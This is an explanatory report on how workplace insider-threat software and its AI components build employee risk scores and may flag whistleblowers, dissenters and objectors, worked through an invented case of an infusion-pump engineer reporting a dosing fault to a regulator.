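# When AI insider-threat systems flag dissenters, objectors and whistleblowers as threats

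## What is an insider-threat system, and why would it notice a whistleblower?

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to an organisation harms it, on purpose or by accident. To find such people early, many companies and government agencies run software that collects data on their staff. An indicator is any behaviour or fact that the software counts towards a person's risk. The software combines these indicators into a risk score, a number that compares the person with colleagues or with their own past. A high score raises an alert, and an analyst then decides whether to escalate the case, which means referring the person for closer investigation. Vendors sell this software under several names, and "insider-risk system" is a general term for it.

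In an invented case, an engineer at a maker of infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein, finds a software fault that can deliver a double dose. Her manager tells her the fault is too rare to delay the product. Over the next two weeks, she opens test reports from projects she does not work on and copies several dozen files into a folder of her own. She used to chat with colleagues all day but now hardly writes to them. Then she sends a long message, with attachments, to the regulator that licenses the pumps.

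An insider-risk system at her company could record all of these steps. A colleague who planned to take the pump's designs to a competitor might leave much the same trail of opening unfamiliar files, copying in bulk, suddenly going quiet and sending company documents outside. The records cover what moved and when, but very little about why, which is the difference between the two employees. Whether the engineer would trigger an alert depends on how her employer has set up the software, but file records alone would give it no reason to score her as a lower risk than the thief.

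### Insiders, dissenters and whistleblowers

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This definition is broad enough to include a repair person with a badge and a former employee who remembers the pricing.

Security staff usually sort insider threats into malicious, negligent and compromised insiders, as Morey Haber, an adviser at the security vendor BeyondTrust, does in Security Magazine. A malicious insider intends harm. A negligent one loses a storage device or ignores a security update. A compromised insider may have done nothing wrong, but an outsider has stolen their password. CISA's scheme also separates carelessness from accidents, such as a mistyped email address, and adds categories for contractors and for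 insiders who collude with outsiders.

CISA's account of malicious insiders matters most for the engineer. It describes them as acting for personal benefit or on a personal grievance, and its examples of their conduct include leaking sensitive information, sabotaging equipment and committing violence. Someone who reports a dangerous product out of concern for patients does not fit that description of motive, but her conduct can still look like leaking. Software that works from records of conduct will tend to group her with leakers, at least until somebody asks her what she was doing.

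Dissenters, objectors and whistleblowers can all end up in her position. A dissenter openly disagrees with the organisation's policy or conduct. An objector refuses an instruction, or declines to take part in something, on grounds of conscience, law or safety. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. One person may be all three within a month. The engineer dissents when she argues with her manager, would become an objector if she refused to sign off the release, and becomes a whistleblower when she writes to the regulator.

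Some whistleblowing is a protected disclosure, meaning a report that the law shields from punishment because of its content and the channel used. An unauthorised disclosure releases information without permission and without that shield. A government analyst who has a classified document that shows wrongdoing may be making a protected disclosure if she takes it to her agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, by the route set out in statute. If she gives the same document to a newspaper, she is ordinarily making an unauthorised disclosure and may be committing a crime. In both cases, she starts by searching for the document on the network, opening it and perhaps saving a copy. She has not yet given it to anyone, so even a lawyer with full access to the logs could not tell which kind of disclosure she will make, or whether she will make one.

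A wrong flag can lead to retaliation against such people, which is punishment for reporting or objecting and includes dismissal, demotion, bad reviews and loss of a security clearance. Even if no one is punished, a wrong flag can have a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech or reports because they fear being watched or punished.

### What the products do

*Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024) documents the main kinds of software in detail. Wolfie Christl, of the Vienna research institute Cracked Labs, worked from vendors' manuals, training videos and marketing, with funding from the Austrian Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. These sources are good evidence of what the products can do but, as he acknowledges, weak evidence of what employers do with them. The table follows his categories and adds what each product might hold about the engineer.

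| Kind of product | What it does | What it could hold about the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Log aggregation (SIEM, security information and event management) | Gathers activity records from networks, devices and applications in one place and searches them for threats. | The time at which she opened each test report |
| Behaviour analytics (UEBA, user and entity behaviour analytics) | Builds a statistical picture of each person's usual activity and scores departures from it. | A jump in the number of files she opens |
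| Insider risk management | Applies similar profiling specifically to staff, and can add printing, USB use and personnel records. | Her file copying, set beside her last performance review |
| Communication monitoring | Scans email, chat and call transcripts for keywords, or for content that an AI classifier picks out. | The wording of her complaints to colleagues |
| User activity recording | Captures what is on the screen, and sometimes each keystroke. | Her letter to the regulator as she drafts it |

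These functions are less separate than they appear in a table. Many vendors sell several of them together, and one product can send data to another. Sentinel, Microsoft's log-aggregation system, can receive alerts from the company's separate insider-risk product, so a suspicious email and an unusual download may reach an analyst as one case. Some products start scoring a person only after a triggering event, such as a resignation.

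The "AI" in these systems does two jobs. In behaviour analytics, it models normal behaviour for a person or group so that the software can pick out deviations. In communication monitoring, it sorts text, and Christl found that Microsoft's customers can train their own classifier by supplying samples of the kind of message they want to find. An employer could, in principle, supply samples of bribery or complaints.

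So far the engineer's trouble has been that she looks like a thief, but some vendors have also named people rather like her as a target. Christl reproduces a 2017 presentation by the security company Forcepoint that lists "internal activists" who leak information to journalists among possible threats, alongside negligence and data theft. A customer who sets up the software with that category in mind would be deliberately looking for at least some whistleblowers.

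### From classified networks to office software

The US government's programmes grew out of a large leak of classified American material, which WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents, released in the summer of 2010. According to the White House fact sheet *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks* (October 2011), officials responded by forming a committee to review how agencies handled classified information. Agencies cut the number of people who could use removable media, such as USB drives, on their systems. They also began planning common standards for collecting and sharing audit data, the records of what users do.

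President Barack Obama made the effort permanent on 7 October 2011 by signing *Executive Order 13587* (2011). The order requires every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. It also set up an interagency Insider Threat Task Force, co-chaired by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it a year to issue minimum standards binding on the whole executive branch. The task force's job was to protect classified information from "exploitation, compromise, or other unauthorized disclosure", partly by monitoring users.

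Section 7(e) of the order bars insider-threat programmes from seeking to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that are lawful under, and protected by, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, the Inspector General Act of 1978 or similar rules. Agencies therefore have to look for unprotected disclosures without looking for protected ones, though the early signs of both are often the same. Under a later clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

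The scheme has since become routine. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) sets out 26 minimum standards and draws on assessments of more than 97 departments and agencies. Federal rules now require user activity monitoring on all national security systems, which include every classified system and unclassified ones that carry information on weapons or military operations. The guide describes a central hub where analysts combine network records with data from personnel, security, counterintelligence and law-enforcement offices, and it advises agencies to include whistleblower-protection officials in the planning. Agencies may extend their programmes to sensitive unclassified information, and some have done so.

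Since 2016 the government's industrial security manual has required contractors who handle classified information to run their own insider-threat programmes. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital firm, also invested in two makers of behaviour analytics, Interset and RedOwl, as Christl records. In 2017 Forcepoint, then owned by the defence company Raytheon, bought RedOwl and turned its technology into a product for employers in general. These links don't mean that the government created the commercial market, since companies had many reasons of their own to worry about stolen data.

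Microsoft has made it possible for ordinary employers to profile their staff without a specialist defence supplier. Its Purview and Sentinel systems connect closely with Microsoft 365, the package of email, documents and meetings that many employers already use, and can also take in records from other companies' products, such as Zoom and Salesforce. Official advice has widened too, and CISA addresses its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide to organisations of any kind. Infosecurity Magazine reported in September 2026 that the agency had updated the guide with material on remote work, AI used for deception, and employees who leave on bad terms.

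### How much harm insiders do

This software is meant to address a real problem. Some employees steal designs, wreck systems or spy for competitors or foreign states, and passwords and firewalls are poor protection against people with legitimate access. Even Christl, a critic of the industry, accepts that organisations must protect themselves against cyberattacks, data loss and criminal misconduct, and that in several respects the law requires them to.

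Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) provides the broadest recent measure, covering more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches from October 2024 to November 2025. Almost a hundred organisations supplied the cases, including forensic firms, insurers and police forces. Verizon is a telecommunications company that also sells security services, so it benefits from concern about breaches in general. It has less obvious reason to exaggerate insiders' role, and its figures on them are fairly low.

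Insiders had a part in 12% of the breaches, down from 18% the year before, and many of those cases were mistakes. Verizon counts deliberate misuse of access separately, and found it in 766 of 22,624 breaches, about 3.4%. But in 60% of the misuse cases the motive was convenience, as when an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Money was the motive in 33%, espionage in 4% and a grudge in 4%. If those shares hold across all 766 cases, insiders who stole for gain, spied or wanted revenge account for roughly 1.4% of all breaches.

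That is probably an undercount. Verizon describes financially motivated insiders as notoriously hard to detect, and attributes part of the recent fall in misuse to changes in which organisations contribute data and what they can see. Even if cases are rare, a malicious employee with high-level access sometimes does at least as much damage as an outside attacker. But Verizon's published motives for misuse don't include reporting wrongdoing, so if a disclosure to a regulator or a journalist got into the data, it would appear under another label.

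Vendors tend to quote a larger number. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) puts the average cost of insider incidents at $19.5 million a year per organisation and attributes 53% of incidents to negligence, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to stolen credentials. DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, sponsored the report. Ponemon sampled 354 organisations, all of which had already suffered at least one material insider event, so the average does not represent employers in general. Its definition is also wider than Verizon's, because it includes outsiders who log in with a stolen password. Malicious insiders account for $4.7 million of the $19.5 million, less than half the cost of negligence.

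*Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), DTEX's announcement of the results, reports that 63% of organisations in the same sample run a dedicated insider-risk programme and 42% use AI to detect or prevent insider risks. The shares among all employers may well be lower, because firms that have just had an incident are more likely than others to buy protection against the next one.

An employer deciding whether to score its whole staff would want to know the base rate, the share of the workforce who are real threats. The figures above do not provide it, because Verizon counts breaches and Ponemon counts incidents and costs, not employees. Without the base rate, a vendor's false-positive rate (the share of harmless people the system flags) does not reveal the system's precision (the share of flagged people who are real threats).

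## How does the software turn behaviour into a risk score?

Suppose the pump maker runs Forcepoint Behavioral Analytics. Its vendor has published the scoring formulas in a user manual (Forcepoint, 2023) and explained earlier versions to administrators (Forcepoint, 2021). Everfox, formerly Forcepoint Federal, now sells the government product line. The software would collect records of the engineer's two weeks of activity, measure how unusual they are, combine the measurements into a score and show the highest scorers to an analyst.

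The manuals describe the product as Forcepoint ships it. Customers can change almost every setting, so two employers with the same software may score the same person quite differently.

### What the software collects

Forcepoint sorts its data into events and entities. An event is a timestamped activity, such as a login, an email, a file copy, a phone call, a web search or a badge swipe at an office door. The record can include content, such as the body of an email or the transcript of a call. An entity can be a person, a file, a device or a bank account. A person's entry gives their department and location and links their email address, phone number and computer, so that activity on any of them counts towards one score.

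Employers can also give each person ratings from 1 to 10. Forcepoint's examples are "Leaver Risk" and "Insider Threat", and scripts can fill in the values from other databases. The ratings don't change with behaviour, so if a script marked the engineer as a likely leaver last spring, that rating would still count against her now unless someone had edited it. According to the 2021 manual, the software does not rescale these ratings as it does other measurements, so a high rating can have a large effect on the risk score.

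Everfox's 2025 datasheet *EverShield Behavioral Analytics* lists more sources, including performance reviews, pay, termination records, consumer data and public records. It is a sales document, and a customer may connect only a few of these sources.

The software scores only people whom the customer has marked as "monitored entities". Forcepoint recommends marking a few people for testing and all employees once the system goes live. An employer who follows that advice will score the engineer before she has done anything unusual.

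### Measuring what is unusual

The smallest unit of analysis is a feature, a single property of an event, such as a word from a list, the day of the week or the number of recipients. A model uses features, or a count of events, to measure one kind of behaviour over a set period. One model might count the files the engineer copies in a day, and another might count the colleagues she writes to.

The software can judge whether today's count is unusual for the engineer by comparing it with the previous ten periods. The main dashboard uses 24-hour periods, so her baseline there is ten days, which is short enough for a holiday or a new project to distort it. The software then produces a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely today's count is to be an outlier. Customers choose whether to score high values, low values or both. Her copying would score for being high, and her messages would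 score for being low because Forcepoint's standard set of models includes one for people who talk to fewer colleagues than they used to.

The software then compares each person with their colleagues, because a count of files and a count of recipients are on different scales. One of Forcepoint's methods uses only rank, so among 100 monitored people the highest scorer gets 0.99, the next 0.98 and so on, whatever any of them did. Another method divides the logarithm of each person's raw score (plus one) by the logarithm of the highest score (plus one), then multiplies by 0.99. In the manual's example, raw scores of 30, 26 and 17 become 0.99, 0.95 and 0.83.

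Suppose the 17 belongs to the engineer. She did little more than half as much as the top scorer, but her score is not far behind. If the two people above her went on holiday, the same 17 would give her a score of 0.99. The 2021 manual warns of a similar problem when a customer mistakenly monitors a bulk mailing address as a person, because the address's huge volume of email can distort everyone else's scores.

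Forcepoint also means rare features to count for more than common ones, as its guide for administrators states, but the worked example in its manual does the opposite. In the example, a system administrator logs in on a Monday and sends an email about exfiltrating secrets. Out of 100 events, 25 contain the suspicious word, 60 involve an administrator's login and 85 fall on a Monday. The manual subtracts each share from 1, giving 0.75, 0.40 and 0.15, multiplies the three to get 0.045, and takes the negative logarithm, which is 1.35. Monday, the most common feature, raises the score most. If only 10 events in 100 had fallen on a Monday, the same steps would have given 0.57. The mistake may be only in the manual, with the right formula in the code. Even so, an analyst who relied on the manual to explain to the engineer why an event had scored highly could give her the wrong reason.

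### What weights and thresholds decide

The simplest way to combine several measurements is a weighted sum. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026), a paper from the University of Illinois Chicago, defines an "Insider Threat Score" of this kind:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is the strength of one signal, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight of that signal. Say the engineer's signals are 0.9 for file access, 0.6 for email, 0.1 for login times and 0 for USB use, and the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Her score is 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.01 + 0, or 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5 she triggers an alert, and with a threshold of 0.6 she does not. If the employer instead gave email a weight of 0.5 and file access 0.2, the same behaviour would score 0.49, just below the lower threshold.

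The weights therefore determine which conduct counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold flags more thieves to the analysts, but also more harmless people.

The paper's method statistically fits the weights to past records in which somebody has labelled the breaches, finding those that best separate malicious users from the rest. If a company had labelled an earlier report to a regulator as a breach, the fitted weights would tend to raise the score of the next person who reported to a regulator. Administrators can also set weights using their own judgement. Everfox advertises that its customers can change how much weekend activity or an upload to cloud storage counts.

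*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* describes a system with two risk thresholds. The system does nothing below the lower threshold. Between the two, an isolated anomaly leads to extra monitoring. If the signals form a chain, such as a login followed by file collection and a transfer out, each member of a committee of detectors, rule engines or human reviewers recommends a response, and the system takes the median. Above the upper threshold, it takes the most severe recommendation from any member. This rule is meant to fail safe when the risk looks high, but it protects the employer rather than the person flagged. The paper's simulation has 25 committee members, so one vote to suspend access would override 24 votes for monitoring.

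This is a research design, tested on synthetic records of 4,000 users. The model also has only four types of user: loyal, negligent, disgruntled and malicious. An employee who discloses documents out of loyalty to patients doesn't clearly fit any of them.

### How Forcepoint reaches a score out of 100

Forcepoint adds a layer between its models and the final score. It groups models on one theme, such as data exfiltration (moving data out of the organisation), into scenarios, and uses the scenarios to calculate the score. Everfox's 2025 datasheet describes the same three layers of features, models and scenarios.

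The two manuals give different formulas for combining model scores into a scenario score. In the 2021 version, the software averages the logarithms of the model scores and then exponentiates the result, which gives the geometric mean. In the 2023 version, it subtracts each model score from 1, takes the negative logarithm of the result and averages those. The table applies both formulas to the engineer and to an invented colleague. Her model scores are the ones in Forcepoint's example.

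| Person | Two model scores | 2021 formula | 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.83 and 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Colleague | 0.99 and 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

The columns use different scales, so only the order within each one matters, and the two formulas put these two people in opposite orders. The geometric mean ranks people higher when they are fairly unusual in several ways at once. The later formula rises steeply as any model score nears 1, so a single extreme measurement can outweigh a broad pattern. Both are defensible, because some thieves reveal themselves by one huge transfer and others by many smaller signs. But the choice of formula determines which of the two people an analyst sees first, and neither person is likely to know that anyone made that choice.

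According to Forcepoint, its software leaves out any model with no matching events instead of counting it as zero. A person with one high score and no others can therefore outrank someone with several low ones.

The software averages a person's scenario scores and converts the average to a final score from 0 to 100. In the 2023 manual's example, scenario scores of 0.63 and 0.78 average 0.705. The software then calculates 1 − e^(−0.705), which is 0.51, and the dashboard shows 51. Forcepoint calls this a percentage, but the calculation does not use data on how often people with such scores turned out to be stealing, so a score of 51 does not mean a 51% chance that the person is a threat.

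Under the default settings, a person's score can also change for reasons unrelated to them. In the 2021 version, every scenario an analyst saves feeds into the dashboard unless an administrator restricts the list, so an analyst who is trying out an idea can change the scores of the whole staff.

### Risk levels

Forcepoint adds a second number, the risk level, when a customer links the product to its data-loss-prevention software, which can stop sensitive files from leaving. The level runs from 1 to 5 and is a weighted average of the risk score over time, with recent high scores counting more than older low ones. Forcepoint says this makes the level more likely to "rise quickly and drop slowly".

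If the engineer scores highly for several days and then returns to her usual work, her level can stay above that of a colleague who now scores higher. This makes sense for security, since one quiet day is poor evidence that a threat has passed. But for someone flagged by mistake, the consequences last longer than the behaviour that triggered them.

An administrator can override the level for a chosen period to reflect information the software lacks. For example, an administrator who knew that the engineer was looking into a safety fault could lower it. An administrator could also raise it, and the software logs either change.

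### Triggering events

Forcepoint scores monitored people all the time, but many policies in Microsoft's Purview wait for a triggering event. Microsoft explains in its guide to policy templates (ready-made combinations of triggers and indicators) that an employer can name someone in a policy, but the policy will not evaluate that person's activity until the trigger occurs or an administrator adds them by hand.

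The template for departing users is the clearest case. A resignation or termination date from the HR system triggers it, as does the deletion of the person's account from the company directory. The policy then scores activity around the time of departure, such as downloading files, printing them and copying them to personal cloud storage. The engineer has not resigned, so this policy would not score her activity.

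The "Data leaks" template can start scoring a user after an attempt to move data out, or after a serious alert from data-loss-prevention software. "Data leaks by risky users" can start after a poor performance review, a performance improvement notice or a change in job level. It can also start when a classifier marks a message as potentially threatening, harassing or discriminatory, and nobody has to check that result first. If the engineer's manager responded to her objections with a bad review, that review could start the scoring.

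Triggers limit how many people the software scores at any one time. Once a policy has a match, though, it can also examine earlier activity, and customers set how much. According to Microsoft's overview of the settings, all indicators are off until the customer selects some, so a cautious employer can score very little. Customers can also create priority groups for "more sensitive risk scoring", based on people's position, access or "risk history". Someone the system has flagged before could end up in such a group and reach the next alert sooner.

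### When a score changes what someone can do

A high score can restrict a person's access before any analyst reviews the case. Forcepoint's product sends risk levels to the data-loss-prevention software every hour, and the customer decides what that software does at each level.

Microsoft's equivalent is Adaptive Protection. The company's *Help dynamically mitigate risks with Adaptive Protection* describes three risk levels: minor, moderate and elevated. Under the quick setup, the elevated level requires at least three high-severity sequences of activity that could move data out of the organisation. Ten risky downloads in a day may count as a single "insight", so a burst of copying does not necessarily put someone at the top level. Customers can also define the levels themselves, and can base a level on alerts the software has generated without waiting for an analyst to confirm them.

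Microsoft's *Configure Adaptive Protection* gives an example in which people at the minor risk level see tips about company policy, those at the moderate level can override a block on sharing a file if they give a reason, and those at the elevated level cannot share it at all. In a fuller Microsoft example, elevated users also cannot print files covered by the policy or copy them to the clipboard, a USB device or a network share. Another policy can block elevated users from Office 365 apps. If an elevated user deletes emails or files, the system can keep them for 120 days.

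The best argument for automatic restrictions is speed, since a thief can copy a product's designs long before an analyst opens the alert. The restrictions are also temporary, because the level resets after seven days by default, or sooner if an analyst dismisses the alert. But the seven days start again if the person meets the criteria a second time, and a customer can keep the level in place even after a dismissal. At the elevated level, the engineer might be unable to print or copy the test reports she wanted to show the regulator.

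The quick setup covers all users, but its blocking rules stay in a test or report-only mode until an administrator turns them on. Microsoft does not say how many customers have turned them on.

The Illinois model assumes that repeated adverse interventions, such as restrictions, make a user more willing to take risks. This assumption comes from behavioural economics, not from findings about real staff. If it holds, a system that wrongly restricts people could create some of the risk it is meant to detect.

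### What language models add

The scoring described so far relies on counts, word lists and statistics. Since 2025, vendors have added large language models, which can analyse a message in context and generate a written explanation of why an alert matters.

Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents* explains that Purview's older scoring still produces the alerts. An AI agent reads them and sorts them into groups such as "Needs attention" and "Less urgent", using the person's activity, the type of policy, and HR information such as a change of role. A related tool summarises the case and suggests next steps, which can include escalation. Microsoft's list of the agent's permissions includes reading the content of the files involved. Microsoft's marketplace page, *Insider Risk Management triage agent*, advertises that the agent evaluates the "potential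 intent" behind an activity.

A language model could help the engineer because it can read her letter to the regulator, which explains her motive, while file logs hold almost nothing about it. The outcome depends on what her employer wants. The agent ranks alerts by the organisation's own risk settings, and its standard groups describe urgency, with no group for reports that the law may protect. Microsoft designed the agent to take instructions in plain language, such as to focus on people who share design documents after resigning. In principle, an employer could instruct it to send messages addressed to regulators to a lawyer for careful handling, or to move them to the top of the queue.

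Analysts' ability to correct the agent has varied. In a November 2025 update, when the agent became generally available, Microsoft (2025) said that analysts' feedback would go to the company but not into the agent's memory. It also temporarily switched off custom instructions and planned to restore them in 2026. The permissions list, however, includes storing feedback and applying it to alerts. If the agent ranks someone's lawful report as urgent, an analyst's correction may not carry over to the next case unless the agent stores it.

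Language models can also link evidence from different sources and days. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tests this in a simulated company over 51 days. The models first pick out suspicious activity from chat, email, login and file records, and later write a verdict that cites the evidence. In one scenario, an attacker phones an employee and then logs in to that employee's account. The login is recorded under the employee's name, so a system that examines one person at a time will tend to suspect the employee. A model that connects the call with the login can clear the employee, although some models in the test still blamed them.

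Accounts of real deployments are much rarer than product pages. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in use at the security centre of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company where some of the researchers work. Several language models vote on whether a log entry is malicious. Each vote is weighted by how well that model did in earlier tests, and models with weak results get no vote. The system marks an entry as abnormal if more than half of the weighted vote is for malicious. The researchers report that the system cut manual review by about 90%. That figure measures labour saved at one company and doesn't show whether the system picked out the right people.

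Researchers have been more cautious than vendors about how much work to give language models. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, a September 2025 survey, judged that log parsing, which turns raw log lines into structured data, was the only detection task for which the models were ready for everyday use. The field has moved on since then, but *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) still recommends that fixed rules decide in advance which alerts a language model may close. In that study, which concerns security alerts in general, the model dismissed a third of the real attacks when it filtered alerts on its own.

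### The analyst's decision

Both Forcepoint and Microsoft leave the decision to open an investigation to a person. Forcepoint's dashboard lists the "Top 50 Entities of Interest" in order of risk score. A list like this will tend to fill up even if nobody has done anything wrong, because it shows whoever scores highest. From the dashboard, an analyst can open the events behind a score, see what the person did just before and after, and escalate an event or close it with a written note.

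It is hard to tell from outside how carefully analysts do this in practice, because vendors' documents describe what an analyst can check but not how long anyone spends checking. The documents do show a push for speed. *Introducing a faster, more intelligent, end-to-end insider risk investigation experience* (MSlotwinski, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, announced an extra layer of AI reasoning to find risk patterns in alerts. Microsoft (2026) listed improvements to the agent's pattern summaries as launched by July. In the same month, Microsoft (2026) announced that the summaries would also appear in Defender, its wider security product, between August and December. More of the people who handle alerts will therefore first learn about a case from an AI summary.

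Some of the new features should reduce mistakes. The blog post describes a preview that lets an analyst read a file or message right away and rule out a false alarm. Another lets the analyst open a case and bring in investigators, lawyers or HR without waiting for the system to download the content. The preview might show an analyst that the engineer had written to a regulator about patient safety, but an analyst who skipped it could send her name to HR before anyone had read the letter.

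## Which signals treat dissent, privacy-seeking and refusal as risk?

Whether the pump engineer's name reaches an analyst depends on which indicators her employer has switched on. Few people would object to an indicator for copying design files, but vendors and researchers have also proposed indicators for unhappiness, keeping conversations private and disobeying instructions. Security staff have a reason for each of these, though each can also raise the score of someone behaving lawfully.

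### Dissent

Forcepoint (2023) recommends many of its ready-made models for information security. One of these, "Negative Sentiment", scans communications for negative feeling and "signs of improper discussions". Forcepoint groups it with models for sexual harassment, violent messages, job hunting and money trouble in a scenario called "Negative Workplace Behavior". Christl found that the company's standard keyword list for sentiment, which customers can edit, included "anger", "disappointed" and "mockery".

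Security teams look for negative words because some angry employees later sabotage systems or steal data, and they may put their anger in writing first. But it is hard to object without using negative words. If the engineer wrote to her manager that she was disappointed by the decision to ship a faulty pump, her message would match the list. A colleague secretly selling the pump's designs would have no reason to write such a message.

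Ruohonen and Saddiqa (2024), in *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?*, reviewed 82 research papers and doubted how well sentiment analysis tracks what people feel. They also found that the literature treats disgruntlement as the main emotional trigger for an attack. Some papers place a stage of "counterproductive behavior" between disgruntlement and the attack, such as emailing complaints to supervisors and colleagues. On that theory, the engineer's objection would count against her because she raised it with her manager, as most employers ask staff to do.

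Forcepoint targets whistleblowing more directly, with a model called "Whistleblowing" in its "Illicit Workplace Behavior" scenario, next to two models for espionage. Forcepoint describes the target as a person who is "in contact with media domains" and shows "signs of willingness to leak company information". A leak to the press can expose trade secrets or customers' data, and can't be undone. Requiring signs of willingness to leak should also keep the model from flagging a press officer who regularly emails reporters.

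Neither condition depends on what the information reveals, so an employee who leaks next year's product plans and one who leaks proof that a product is killing people both fit the description. The engineer wrote to a regulator, not a newspaper, so the model as described may not apply to her. But customers can edit the lists of words and web domains, so an employer could add the regulator's domain.

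Forcepoint's 2017 presentation, which named "internal activists" who leak to journalists, also listed "disgruntled employees" who had had a "huge fight with the boss". Christl documents a similar category in an Intel white paper on insider threats, which included the activist, a "highly motivated" supporter of a cause, among the types of employee who might harm a company. Both companies were describing types of people. People with a cause do sometimes leak or destroy things, but a category this broad also includes the employee who campaigns openly for safer products. Christl accepts that monitoring files may be justified against industrial espionage in some cases, but regards its use against media leaks as a slippery slope.

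A bad review or a demotion can trigger Purview's template for data leaks by "risky users". A similar template covers breaches of security policy. Microsoft justifies both by saying that "employment stressors" might make risky activity more likely. To use the data-leak template, a customer must set up the feed from the HR system for "disgruntlement indicators", create a "dedicated disgruntlement policy" for messages, or do both.

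The template treats a demotion, which is the employer's decision, as evidence of how the employee feels. Some demoted people are furious and others are relieved, and a whistleblower's demotion may be punishment for her report. The demotion alone does not raise an alert, because the template then scores what she does with files. Microsoft hides people's names from analysts by default, which may keep a manager's grudge out of the review, but the scoring begins before that review.

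*Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025) shows that this thinking extends beyond individual vendors. The paper is from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US membership body for public, private and academic organisations that work on security. It describes AI that flags "emotional disengagement" and sorts the people concerned into types. One type is angry employees, "emotionally reactive individuals who may lash out or leak data in protest". The paper's example is a Defense Intelligence Agency employee accused in 2025 of trying to share classified information out of anger at President Trump.

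The warning signs INSA lists include a change of tone in messages, a shift in what someone accesses and a dip in productivity. The engineer could show all three. INSA's suggested response to angry employees is fairly mild. It recommends engaging with them early or involving HR, and warns against "undue assumptions about intent". It says that not every disengaged employee is a threat, but that organisations should notice every pattern of disengagement and evaluate it "through a risk lens". An employer that followed this advice would open some kind of assessment on many unhappy people, even if it meant to help most of them.

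### Privacy-seeking

Two of Forcepoint's models concern people who seem to be avoiding scrutiny. "IT Oversight Evasion" covers activity that could hide a data theft from the IT department, before or after it happens. This is close to ordinary security work, because a thief has a motive to hide the theft and most employees have nothing similar to hide. "Oversight Evasion" is much broader, since it scans communications for signs that someone is trying to avoid oversight. An employee who asks a colleague to phone instead of writing could be planning a theft, but she could also want to talk about a pregnancy or a supervisor who bullies her.

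Whistleblowers have more reason than most to want privacy. They may need to consult a lawyer, protect a colleague who gave them information or keep a manager from learning of a report before the regulator reads it. If the engineer did any of this on her work account, her caution could look like concealment, and in a sense it would be, but the software could not detect that she was hiding from the person she had accused.

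The same problem affects tools for private browsing and email. Forcepoint's web filter, a separate product, sorts websites into risk classes. Christl reports that it puts "Proxy Avoidance" sites, which help people get round filters, in the "Legal Liability" class with hacking, gambling and weapons. It puts the sites of professional and worker organisations under "Productivity Loss". Employers have good reason to block tools that hide uploads or let in malware, and because the categories are mainly for filtering, a visit does not automatically raise an employee's risk score. But Forcepoint's behaviour analytics can take in web activity and proxy logs, and a customer could build a risk indicator from them. An employee who looked up a union's advice on reporting a hazard might then appear in the data as a risk.

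Private accounts are a stronger signal when company data goes into them. Microsoft's templates for data theft and data leaks score people who copy files to personal messaging and storage services. Many thieves would take files this way, but people also take work home this way for convenience, the most common motive in Verizon's misuse cases. A whistleblower may copy documents because she expects to lose access to the evidence. Whether that is lawful depends on the documents and the country.

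Forcepoint also scores employees on signs of withdrawal. Its "Recipient Cardinality" model picks out people who talk to fewer employees than they used to, and "Corporate Disengagement" picks out people who have stopped using the company's main systems. This has some basis in social bond theory, according to which people with strong ties to an organisation are less likely to harm it. Ruohonen and Saddiqa describe it as one of several theories that insider-threat researchers have taken from criminology.

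People write to fewer colleagues for many other reasons, such as illness, a new project or a quiet month. A whistleblower may do so because her colleagues have started to avoid her, in which case the indicator would partly measure how they treat her.

Monitoring itself can have a similar effect. Ruohonen and Saddiqa report research suggesting that intrusive monitoring and profiling cause stress, alienate employees and lower morale. Someone who learns that the company scans its chats may say less in them. If this also changed how many people they wrote to, the software would record the change as a rise in risk.

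### Refusal

Refusal is harder to find in computer logs, because someone who declines to sign a form doesn't download anything. Usually a manager records it. Greitzer, Kangas and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying at-Risk Employees*, built a model around such records at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They worked with HR staff to define 12 indicators that a manager would probably notice, and proposed combining them with computer monitoring.

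One indicator, "disregard for authority", applies to an employee who disregards "rules, authority or policies" and who feels above the rules or thinks they apply only to others. Insider attacks nearly always break a rule, so it is reasonable to suspect that smaller breaches come first. Feeling above the rules is arrogance, but disregarding authority would also describe the engineer if she refused to sign off the pump's release. An objector in her position would probably think the safety rules apply to everybody, including her manager.

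The HR staff estimated how often each behaviour would be serious enough to cause concern in a workforce of about 4,000, thinking mostly of research scientists. They also judged how much suspicion each behaviour should raise on its own. The table gives the five indicators they considered most serious, with absenteeism for comparison. The numbers of people are calculated from the percentages.

| Indicator | Estimated share of staff in a year | People in a workforce of 4,000 | Weight when seen alone |
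|---|---|---|---|
| Disgruntlement | 2.5% | 100 | 0.40 |
| Disregard for authority | 7.5% | 300 | 0.34 |
| Disengagement | 4.0% | 160 | 0.31 |
| Not accepting feedback | 6.0% | 240 | 0.28 |
| Anger management issues | 1.9% | 76 | 0.26 |
| Absenteeism | 1.0% | 40 | 0.06 |

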